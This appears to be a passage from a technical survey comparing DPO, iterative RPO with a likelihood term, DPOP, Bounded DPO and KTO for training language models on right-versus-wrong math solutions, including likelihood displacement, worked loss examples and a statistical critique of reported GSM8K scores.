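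In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this result likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as training reduces the loss. The probability that the two solutions lose must go to other text, and the DPO loss doesn't control which text. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that after DPO the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses dropped sharply on test data too.

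### Four rounds of training on Llama-2-70B

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy on the chat version of Llama 2 70B. The model generated 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They added the human-written solution to the right ones, so that every problem had at least one, and then formed 10 pairs per problem, each with a right and a wrong solution. They dropped problems that had no wrong solutions, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

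They ran four such rounds. Each round started from the model that the previous one had produced, sampled new solutions from it, and used it as the reference model. The loss added a second term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the correct solution. The new term is the SFT loss on that solution, averaged over its tokens. After trying several values they settled on $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

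The added term pushes up the log-probability of a 100-token correct solution with a constant strength of 0.01. DPO's push, which is $\beta$ times the weight on the pair, starts at 0.05 and shrinks to 0.012 once the implicit rewards differ by 2. The added term is therefore much weaker than DPO's push at first, but about as strong later.

The team ran the same comparison on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Except in the two voting rows, the model gives one answer per problem.

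| Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Plain DPO after that SFT | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round one | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| The same, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Majority vote of 32, before training | 70.7 | 82.9 | 18.8 |
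| Majority vote of 32, last round | 88.7 | 87.9 | 29.1 |

The clearest result is on GSM8K, where the modified loss beat plain DPO by 11 points using the same round-one pairs. Plain DPO did worse than SFT, and when run after SFT it lowered the model's accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3%. With the added term, the model reached 73.1% whether or not it had gone through SFT. On MATH, plain DPO didn't improve the original model and lowered the SFT model's accuracy by 6 points.

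Pang and colleagues found that SFT on the correct training solutions also raised the log-probabilities of the wrong ones, to nearly the same level. They suggest this is why SFT did worse than the modified loss, which made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Under plain DPO on GSM8K, the correct solutions became less likely during training, especially when it started from the SFT model.

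The results on the other two datasets make it less clear that the fall in probability caused the poor accuracy. Under plain DPO, the log-probabilities of correct solutions barely rose on both ARC and MATH, but accuracy improved by 5 points on ARC and not at all on MATH. On GSM8K, accuracy improved by 6 points even though the correct solutions became less likely. The experiment is strong evidence that the likelihood term helped this model, but weaker evidence about why it helped.

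Later rounds added less. GSM8K accuracy went from 73.1% to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%, and the last gain was about seven test problems. Doubling the number of pairs in round one gave only 74.8%, so fresh solutions mattered more than extra pairs. As the model improved, it also produced fewer wrong solutions to train on. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two GSM8K rounds to try to get enough of them. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000.

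ARC also tests how much label noise the method can tolerate. The method gained 9 points even though some of the "correct" reasoning that the model trained on must have been unsound, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

Without any training, a majority vote over 32 solutions raised GSM8K accuracy by 15 points, nearly as much as the first round of training did, but it required 32 times as much sampling on every new problem. After four rounds of training, voting added only 7 points. On ARC the gain from voting shrank from 5 points to 1, while on MATH it grew from 6 to 8. So training replaced part of the gain from voting on the two easier tasks, but not on MATH. Pang and colleagues did not train an outcome reward model, so their results don't show how best-of-N would have compared.

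### Why both probabilities fall

Right and wrong solutions to the same problem share a lot of text. For example, two solutions to the cookie problem might both open with "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", after which one converts to 96 cookies and divides by 16, while the other divides 8 by 16 without converting. The shared opening has the same probability in both solutions, so its two contributions to the bracket in the DPO gradient cancel exactly. After the solutions diverge, the wording still overlaps, but the preceding text differs, so the contributions no longer cancel exactly. Making "divide by 16" less likely in the wrong solution can also make it less likely in the right one, because the same parameters produce both.

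A little algebra shows when this overlap is enough to drag the correct solution down. As before, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

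If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their inner product is 1.5, the log-probability of the correct solution changes by −0.5 and that of the wrong one by −2.5. Both fall, but the gap between them grows. Researchers call this gradient entanglement. *ChainPrune* (2026) uses it to explain why reasoning got worse when DPO trained models to prefer short chains of thought.

Razin and colleagues turned a similar idea into a test of the data. They sum the model's internal representations over the tokens of each response, giving a vector $H_w$ for the preferred response and $H_l$ for the rejected one. Their score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$, which has the same form as the first expression above with the sign reversed, so a high score should predict a fall in the preferred response's probability. On two datasets of general chat preferences, they trained models separately on groups of 512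 pairs with different scores. On the larger dataset, the probability of the preferred responses fell further as the score increased, and it rose in the groups with low scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall, although earlier work had attributed it to pairs with a small edit distance. They did not test mathematics, where the two solutions in a pair might be more alike than two chat replies.

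A third explanation is that pushing down a wrong step can shift probability towards the model's favourite step and away from the others, including the correct one. Suppose the model gives four possible next steps probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and one training update pushes down the last. In a language model's output layer, that update raises the score of every other option in proportion to its current probability, so the favourite gains most. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 82%, 14%, 3% and 1%. The second and third options become less likely although the update targeted only the last, and either could be the correct step. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with identifying this "squeezing effect" in DPO in 2025.

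*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a further argument that a fall in probability is inevitable. Averaged over solutions sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio of policy to reference equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. This helps to explain why the drop was worse after SFT on the correct solutions, since SFT had made those solutions typical of the reference model. But the fall isn't inevitable for right-or-wrong data, because the average also covers wrong samples, and the correct ones can rise in probability if the wrong ones fall far enough.

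*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cause of the falling probability in DPO's objective. It proves that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which penalizes drift from the original policy only on responses in the dataset. The optimal policy under that objective gives every response in the dataset, preferred or not, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its original probability. The proof assumes that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it. This is nearly always true in mathematics, because a problem has many correct solutions and the dataset contains only a few.

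### When the fall does no harm

For the same reason, a fall in the probability of a correct solution can be harmless. Pass@1 depends on the combined probability of all correct solutions, and any single one is a tiny part of that. The cookie problem, for example, can be solved by finding the total of 8 dozen and converting it to 96, or by finding that each batch has 24 cookies and multiplying by four. If training moves probability from the first solution to the second, pass@1 doesn't change.

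Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the one that lost it, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In one catastrophic case, training a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. In another, they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, largely because most of the training pairs contrasted one refusal with another.

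Right-versus-wrong pairs avoid that problem, since the two solutions always differ in outcome. But in mathematics, probability that shifts away from a correct solution is more likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses to a reasoning problem are correct, and cites several studies in which DPO made reasoning worse. DPO also made reasoning worse in the Eurus study, which compared it with KTO on the same data.

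DPO did better in *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Plain DPO with only 5,800 pairs raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 63.7% to 66.6% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning. On MATH, a DeepSeek model of the same size barely improved, from 34.8% to 34.9%, and more fine-tuning on correct solutions would have done better than DPO. Hwang and colleagues think outcome labels give too weak a signal on hard problems. They argue for applying DPO to single steps because plain DPO lowers the probability of every token in a wrong solution, including the sound steps before the first mistake.

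The likelihood term isn't always necessary. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition-style problems, again with right-versus-wrong pairs. Plain DPO on solutions sampled once, before training, raised MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%. Sampling new solutions from the current policy at every step raised it to 58.7%, and refreshing the sampling model only every 100 steps did just as well, at 58.9%. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding the likelihood term to these runs with fresh solutions. They think this is because the correct solutions hadn't become much less likely.

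They also tried pairing every correct solution with every wrong one, instead of drawing one pair at random, and saw no substantial change. This suggests that the important factor was how recently the policy had produced the solutions, which fits Pang and colleagues' finding that a second round works better than using twice as many first-round pairs.

### Ways to keep the correct solution likely

Several modified losses tackle the fall directly. DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which Pal and co-workers proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever the correct solution becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

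$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r(y_w))\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ can be large. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives a range of 5 to 500 for the original experiments.

Cho and colleagues object that DPOP still allows the loss to approach zero by suppressing the wrong solution alone. With $\lambda = 5$, the loss is below its starting value whenever the wrong solution's log-ratio has fallen more than six times as far as the correct one's. Their own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much suppression can lower the loss by replacing the policy's probability for the wrong solution with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. An equal mixture can't fall below half the reference model's probability, however unlikely the wrong solution becomes under the policy, so further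 reductions in the loss have to come from making the correct solution more likely.

These losses behave differently in the earlier example, where the correct solution's log-ratio has fallen to −5 and the wrong one's to −25. The table applies each loss to this example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a correct solution of 100 tokens. For the likelihood term, it counts only the change since the start of training.

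| Loss | Before training | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| DPO with likelihood term, divided by length | 0.693 | 0.177 |
| DPO with likelihood term, not divided | 0.693 | 5.127 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.974 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.931 |

The fall in the correct solution's probability would increase the loss under DPOP and Bounded DPO, but the loss that Pang and colleagues used would still drop sharply. Their added term pushes the correct solution's probability up throughout training but does not rule out a fall.

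Cho and colleagues argue that with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the likelihood term pushes on the correct solution at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and moves the policy away from the reference model. This holds for the version they analyse, which does not divide the term by the solution's length. With that division, the term's push on a 100-token solution starts at a fifth of DPO's.

Their comparison on GSM8K used Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Plain DPO scored 27.5%, DPO with the likelihood term 26.9%, DPOP 29.0% and Bounded DPO 30.0%. They ran each method once, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of test problems, so the order could easily change on a second run. The results show no sign of the 11-point gain that the likelihood term brought to Llama-2-70B.

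Choosing better pairs is another option. In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-adjusted version of their measure. This raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. The benefit for mathematics is untested, and a developer with 60,000 maths pairs might hesitate to discard 95% of them. Hwang and colleagues selected their maths pairs for dissimilarity, but they used edit distance, which failed to predict the fall in probability on chat data.

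The 37% figure comes from the shape of the KL divergence, and Pipano and colleagues show that other penalties don't lead to the same result. They tested one of these, SquaredPO, on summaries of Reddit posts, where it performed about as well as DPO.

### What the wrong solutions contribute

SFT avoids pushing down wrong solutions by leaving them out, but on GSM8K it finished 8 points behind the modified loss in round one. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what this downward push does over a whole training run. They split the DPO gradient into the part that pushes correct solutions up and the part that pushes wrong solutions down. At intervals, they measured whether each part was moving the model towards or away from the answers it would give at the end of training.

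On prompts from a different dataset than the training data, the upward push on preferred responses moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the downward push on rejected ones held it back. Later the roles switched, and the downward push moved the model towards those answers. On new prompts similar to the training data, the upward push accounted for most of the movement throughout training. Removing the downward push during the early phase lowered the model's win rate against other models' answers. Wang and colleagues interpret the downward push's early resistance as a form of regularisation that stops the model from fitting the preferred responses too quickly.

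They then tried a schedule that starts with more weight on the preferred responses and gradually shifts it to the rejected ones. It beat standard DPO on chat benchmarks for all the models they tested. They did not test this version of DPO on mathematics. In their one mathematical test, on MATH-500, they applied a related adjustment to a reinforcement-learning method and also found an improvement.

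Training curves alone aren't enough to judge any of these methods. The gap between right and wrong solutions grew in every GSM8K run that Pang and colleagues plotted, including those that ended with poor accuracy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a more extreme case from 2026, in which a Llama model trained with different values of $\beta$ tended to reason worse on logic tasks the wider the gap was (correlation −0.91).

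## KTO and its 13.5-point lead on GSM8K

DPO computes one loss for each pair of solutions, so a large fall in the wrong solution's probability can make up for a smaller fall in the right one's. KTO computes a separate loss for each solution. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *KTO* that replacing DPO with KTO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 13.5 points. But the training data were general chat preferences, not graded mathematics solutions, and the test almost certainly used only 200 questions.

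### From gambles to a training loss

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome $z$ with a reference point $z_0$, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a value function to people's responses to monetary gambles. A gain of $d$ relative to the reference point is worth $d^{\alpha}$, and a loss of $d$ is worth $-\lambda d^{\alpha}$. The median fitted values were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With $z_0 = 0$, gaining $100 is then worth about 58 and losing $100 about −129. Each further dollar counts for less because $\alpha$ is below 1, so gaining $200 is worth only 1.84 times as much as gaining $100.

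In place of money, KTO uses the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, $r_\theta(x,y)$. This is the implicit reward before scaling by $\beta$, which KTO applies at a later step. Because the exponent $\alpha$ made training numerically unstable, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with the logistic function, which also flattens out for large gains and large losses. The loss is an average over single marked solutions:

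$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable solutions count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies to $y$. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion, even though it is based on prospect theory. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner.

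The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Computing it properly would mean sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead mismatches problems and solutions within a small batch. It scores the solution to problem 2 as an answer to problem 1, the solution to problem 3 as an answer to problem 2, and so on, with the first solution going to the last problem:

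$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{j} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{j} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1.$$

One of these terms might pair the question about Beth's cookies with a solution about dog food. Correctly matched solutions would make a worse baseline, because people or programs have often picked them for being especially good or bad, and their log-ratios are unusually large. The estimate is biased and requires an extra forward pass through the model. No gradient passes through $z_0$, so it affects how strongly KTO raises or lowers a solution's probability, but not which of the two it does. If the model has already been through SFT on the same desirable solutions, the estimate soon approaches zero, so developers can skip the calculation and set it to zero.

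### The falling correct solution under KTO

In the earlier DPO example, the correct solution's log-ratio fell to −5 and the wrong one's to −25. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 2$, KTO's loss on the correct solution is $1 - \sigma(-0.7) = 0.668$ and its loss on the wrong one is $1 - \sigma(2.7) = 0.063$. The correct solution therefore accounts for over 90% of the combined loss.

The table compares this case with one that DPO treats the same way, but in which the correct solution has become more likely. The "push" is the factor that multiplies the gradient of a solution's log-probability.

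| | Before training | Correct −5, wrong −25 | Correct +5, wrong −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on the pair | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| KTO loss on the correct solution | 0.500 | 0.668 | 0.426 |
| KTO loss on the wrong solution | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| DPO push on each solution | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| KTO push on the correct solution | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| KTO push on the wrong solution | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

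After the fall, KTO pushes the correct solution up almost four times as hard as it pushes the wrong one down, whereas DPO always pushes equally on both. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025), which applies KTO to models that call external software, similarly argues from the gradients that KTO's separate weights should raise the probability of the correct token in cases where DPO might not.

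This doesn't prevent the fall from starting. KTO's two pushes are equal at first, so overlapping text can lower the correct solution's probability, as in DPO. In the previous section's gradient example (lengths 1 and 2, inner product 1.5), the first KTO step would lower both solutions' probabilities. With the weights that apply after the fall, the next step would raise both, the correct one slightly more. KTO therefore has a correction that DPO lacks. But the two KTO losses still add up to less after the fall (0.731) than before training (1.000), and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate makes both desirable and undesirable examples less likely.

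### The Zephyr experiment

The 13.5-point lead comes from the SFT version of Zephyr, a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on chat conversations. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, which *Insights into Alignment* (2024) describes as 63,000 pairs of chat responses. For KTO, they split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. The table shows per cent accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

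| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| KTO with a DPO-like curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

With one answer per prompt, KTO trained on half as much data and no pairs, but still scored 10 points higher than DPO on GSM8K. Removing $z_0$ lowered KTO's score by 4 points. Replacing $1 - \sigma$ with $-\log \sigma$, the curve DPO uses, lowered it by 11 points, close to DPO's score. The two curves differ most on desirable answers whose probability has fallen a long way, where the gradient is largest with $-\log \sigma$ but close to zero with $1 - \sigma$.

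KTO had no obvious tuning advantage. Every method used DPO's default learning rate, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times that rate. But KTO's GSM8K score did depend on its own settings. Doubling $\lambda_D$ lowered it to 43.0, and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered it to 45.0.

### How many questions?

All fifteen GSM8K scores that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for this experiment are multiples of 0.5. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, each question is worth 0.076 points, so only about one score in five would end in .0 or .5 after rounding to one decimal place. The chance of all fifteen doing so is about one in 30 billion. With a sample of 200 questions, every score would be a multiple of 0.5. The same paper's table of recommended settings for newer models has GSM8K scores such as 60.20 and 57.92, which match 794 and 764 correct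 answers out of 1,319, but it doesn't include DPO.

With 200 questions, the 13.5-point lead is 107 correct answers against 80. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two samples are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4.9 points, and the 95% interval for KTO's lead runs from about 4 to 23 points. Both models presumably answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could narrow the interval, but it would require each model's individual answers. The interval does not account for variation between training runs.

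KTO's lead on GSM8K is thus unlikely to be chance alone. Its 8.5-point lead on BIG-Bench Hard, where the scores don't follow the half-point pattern, makes chance even less likely. The evidence for the smaller GSM8K differences is weaker. Removing $z_0$ lowers the score by 4 points, or eight questions, which is less than one standard error. Using the DPO-like curve lowers it by 11 points, a little over two standard errors.

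### The same comparison on other models

Several later papers report GSM8K scores for models trained on UltraFeedback or similar chat data. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) nearly repeated the Zephyr recipe and also trained three other models. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and used the Adam optimiser instead of RMSProp. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) re-tested models that Meng's team had released. *LSC-DPO* (2026) trained its own models on the same chat data.

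| Starting model | Tested by | SFT | DPO | KTO | KTO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Ethayarajh and colleagues | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Meng and colleagues | 28.1 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 16.7 |
| The same models | Pang, Zhu and colleagues | 38.5 | 30.5 | 39.0 | 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.8 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meng and colleagues | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.0 | 0.3 |
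| The same models | Pang, Zhu and colleagues | 47.5 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | *LSC-DPO* | 49.2 | 55.0 | 53.4 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 68.7 | 49.8 | 57.0 | 7.2 |
| The same, better preference labels | Meng and colleagues | 68.7 | 54.5 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | *LSC-DPO* | 82.2 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 0.5 |

KTO's 16.7-point lead over DPO on Mistral 7B is too large to attribute to sampling error. It is more than nine standard errors on the full test set, which Meng and colleagues' scores suggest they used. But the two methods are about level on Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and none of the three tests on Llama 3 8B shows a clear difference. KTO's lead therefore depends heavily on the starting model. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, both methods left the model worse at arithmetic than SFT had, and KTO leads only because it lowered the score less.

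The scores also depend on the test setup. Pang, Zhu and colleagues scored the same Mistral SFT model 10 points higher than Meng and colleagues did, but the released KTO model only half a point higher. Their scores are again all multiples of 0.5, so they may also have used 200 questions. *FocalPO* (2025) reports 46.6% for the Mistral KTO model. It also reports 75.7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct before training and 77.5% after KTO with the better labels, a small gain where Meng and colleagues measured a small loss. Meng and colleagues suggest that mismatched chat templates, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, may be one reason for the poor GSM8K results.

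This sensitivity may explain how chat data could raise a mathematics score by 10 points or more. Training may change whether the model works step by step or puts the final number where the grader looks for it, without improving its arithmetic. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Zephyr models. In any case, these experiments measure a side effect of chat training, so they are weak evidence about which method learns more from solutions marked right or wrong.

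Meng and colleagues may also have underestimated KTO's performance. They searched learning rates up to $10^{-6}$, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

### Contradictory labels and checked answers

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's success partly to noise in the data. People often disagree about which of two chat replies is better, and even the ratings that language models give can contradict one another. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels, more than half, prefers reply $y_a$ to reply $y_b$, and the rest prefer $y_b$. They prove that the best policy under DPO still favours $y_b$ whenever

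$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x).$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens if $y_b$ is more than 58 times as likely as $y_a$ under the reference model. A KTO update with equal weights always makes $y_a$ more likely relative to $y_b$.

The theorem makes DPO look worse than it is, because it compares DPO's end point with the direction of a KTO step. From the same starting point, DPO also moves towards $y_a$. It stops once the gap in implicit reward matches the 60:40 split in the labels, whereas KTO keeps going.

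KTO's tolerance of contradictory preferences matters less in mathematics. An answer checker gives the same solution the same mark every time, so the contradictions the theorem covers don't arise. The remaining errors are consistent. If the answer key is wrong, the checker marks every correct solution wrong, and following the majority label doesn't help. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise that DPO should work better when preferences have little noise and few contradictions, because KTO risks underfitting.

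Another of their theorems is more relevant to checked answers. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all solutions to a problem leaves the Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged, but it changes KTO's values if $z_0$ stays fixed. The two cases in the earlier table differ by such a shift, since both log-ratios are 10 higher in the second. DPO's loss therefore gives no reason to prefer the case in which the correct solution became more likely, but KTO's does.

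### When KTO gives up on a solution

The risk of underfitting comes from the shape of the gradient. For one solution, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad u = \beta(r_\theta - z_0),$$

with a minus sign for desirable solutions and a plus sign for undesirable ones. The product $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ peaks at 0.25 when the log-ratio equals $z_0$ and approaches zero far from it in either direction. An outcome reward model trained with cross-entropy behaves differently, since its updates stay large on examples it gets badly wrong. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) draws the same contrast for small classifiers, where it describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression.

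Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in ignoring desirable answers to which the policy assigns very low probability, because their labels may be wrong and training on them would fit noise. When the labels come from an answer key, though, such an answer may be a rare correct solution to a hard problem.

KTO stops raising a correct solution's probability once it has fallen far enough below its value under the reference model. Rarity alone doesn't cause this, because every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so even a one-in-a-million solution gets a full-strength update. But if a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, training on the 19 undesirable solutions lowers the probability of text that the correct one may share, so its probability can fall too.

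Long solutions reach that point sooner because the log-ratio adds up over tokens. If each token of a 500-token solution becomes 5% less likely, the total log-ratio is about −26. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, the solution's gradient weight falls to 27% of its initial value. For a 2,000-token solution with the same change per token, it falls below 0.1%. Under DPO, a pair would keep its initial weight if the log-ratios of both solutions fell equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data to reduce underfitting.

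### Unbalanced data

KTO's ability to use unpaired and unbalanced marks applies more directly to reasoning. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples in a chat dataset, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and trained Llama 7B on the rest. GPT-4 still judged the result better than a DPO model trained on all the pairs. In a similar test, they trained Mistral 7B with only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO's answers beat the human-written ones 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full data, a gap within the margin of error.

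To offset an imbalance, they recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ count the desirable and undesirable examples. For the 1:10 dataset they used $\lambda_D = 13.33$ and $\lambda_U = 1$. Three right and five wrong solutions to the cookie problem would call for a $\lambda_D$ between 1.67 and 2.5. If only 5% of solutions are right, it would have to be at least 19. A solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning would then count 19 times as much as a wrong one, and such false positives are most common on hard problems.

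### KTO on reasoning models

In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used data that suited KTO. They asked Qwen3-8B factual questions with its reasoning mode on and off. They marked the reasoning desirable if only the answer with reasoning was right, and undesirable if only the answer without it was right. This gave 4,830 desirable and 2,143 undesirable examples. No question had both desirable and undesirable reasoning, so there were no natural pairs for DPO.

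KTO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions from 67.1% to 69.3%, compared with 68.2% for SFT. It lowered the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 68.4% to 66.5%. KTO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 from 13.6% to 28.5%, but SFT raised it to 36.1%. Wang, Xu and colleagues changed the implicit reward to give more weight to tokens where the type of reasoning shifts in a way typical of desirable or undesirable examples. This modified KTO beat plain KTO on science questions for all three models. None of these tests involved multi-step mathematics, but Step-KTO, which adds marks for individual steps, was tested on it.

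Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison for mathematics in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on worked solutions, with a stronger model's solutions as preferred and a weaker model's as rejected. DPO consistently beat KTO in their preliminary tests, so they used only DPO in later experiments. This fits the advice to prefer DPO on clean data, although the labels depended on which model wrote a solution, not on its final answer. In the Eurus study, which used reasoning data with correctness labels, KTO beat DPO.

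Lee, Zhou and colleagues also checked how much the correctness labels contribute. They formed DPO pairs from one model's solutions to 3,500 problems, using all four combinations of right and wrong for the preferred and rejected solutions. Preferring right solutions to wrong ones gave the best average on mathematics benchmarks, 73.0%, compared with 71.1% before training. But every combination raised the average, even preferring wrong solutions to right ones, and the best was only 1.1 points ahead of the worst. A gain after preference training therefore doesn't alone show that a method learned from the correctness labels.

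*Humanline* (2025) adds a part of prospect theory that KTO had left out, the way people distort probabilities. It builds this distortion into DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. In instruction following, the modified versions trained on previously collected data matched the standard versions trained on fresh samples. In mathematics, the modified training could sample new solutions up to 64 times less often with no loss of performance.

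## DPO, KTO and a reward model on one dataset: the Eurus study

Most of the KTO results so far come from chat data. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained the same model separately with DPO and KTO on pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning solutions, and trained a reward model largely on the same pairs. They called the resulting models Eurus. KTO slightly improved the model's performance in mathematics and DPO worsened it, though later experiments by the same group suggest that the data were partly responsible.

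### Trees of right and wrong attempts

The training set, UltraInteract, contains about 86,000 instructions and 220,000 pairs, drawn from 12 existing datasets of mathematics, programming and logic problems. About half of the pairs are for mathematics problems. Each problem is the root of a tree with at most five turns. Every turn has a correct attempt, which ends the branch, and an incorrect one, which continues it. A Python interpreter runs the incorrect attempt's code, GPT-4 points out the mistake using the reference solution, and a model tries again, which gives another pair. In one example, the first attempt to simplify (−3 − 2i) − (1 + 4i) fails because Python writes the imaginary unit as j. The second attempt runs but gets −2 + 2i instead of −4 − 6i.

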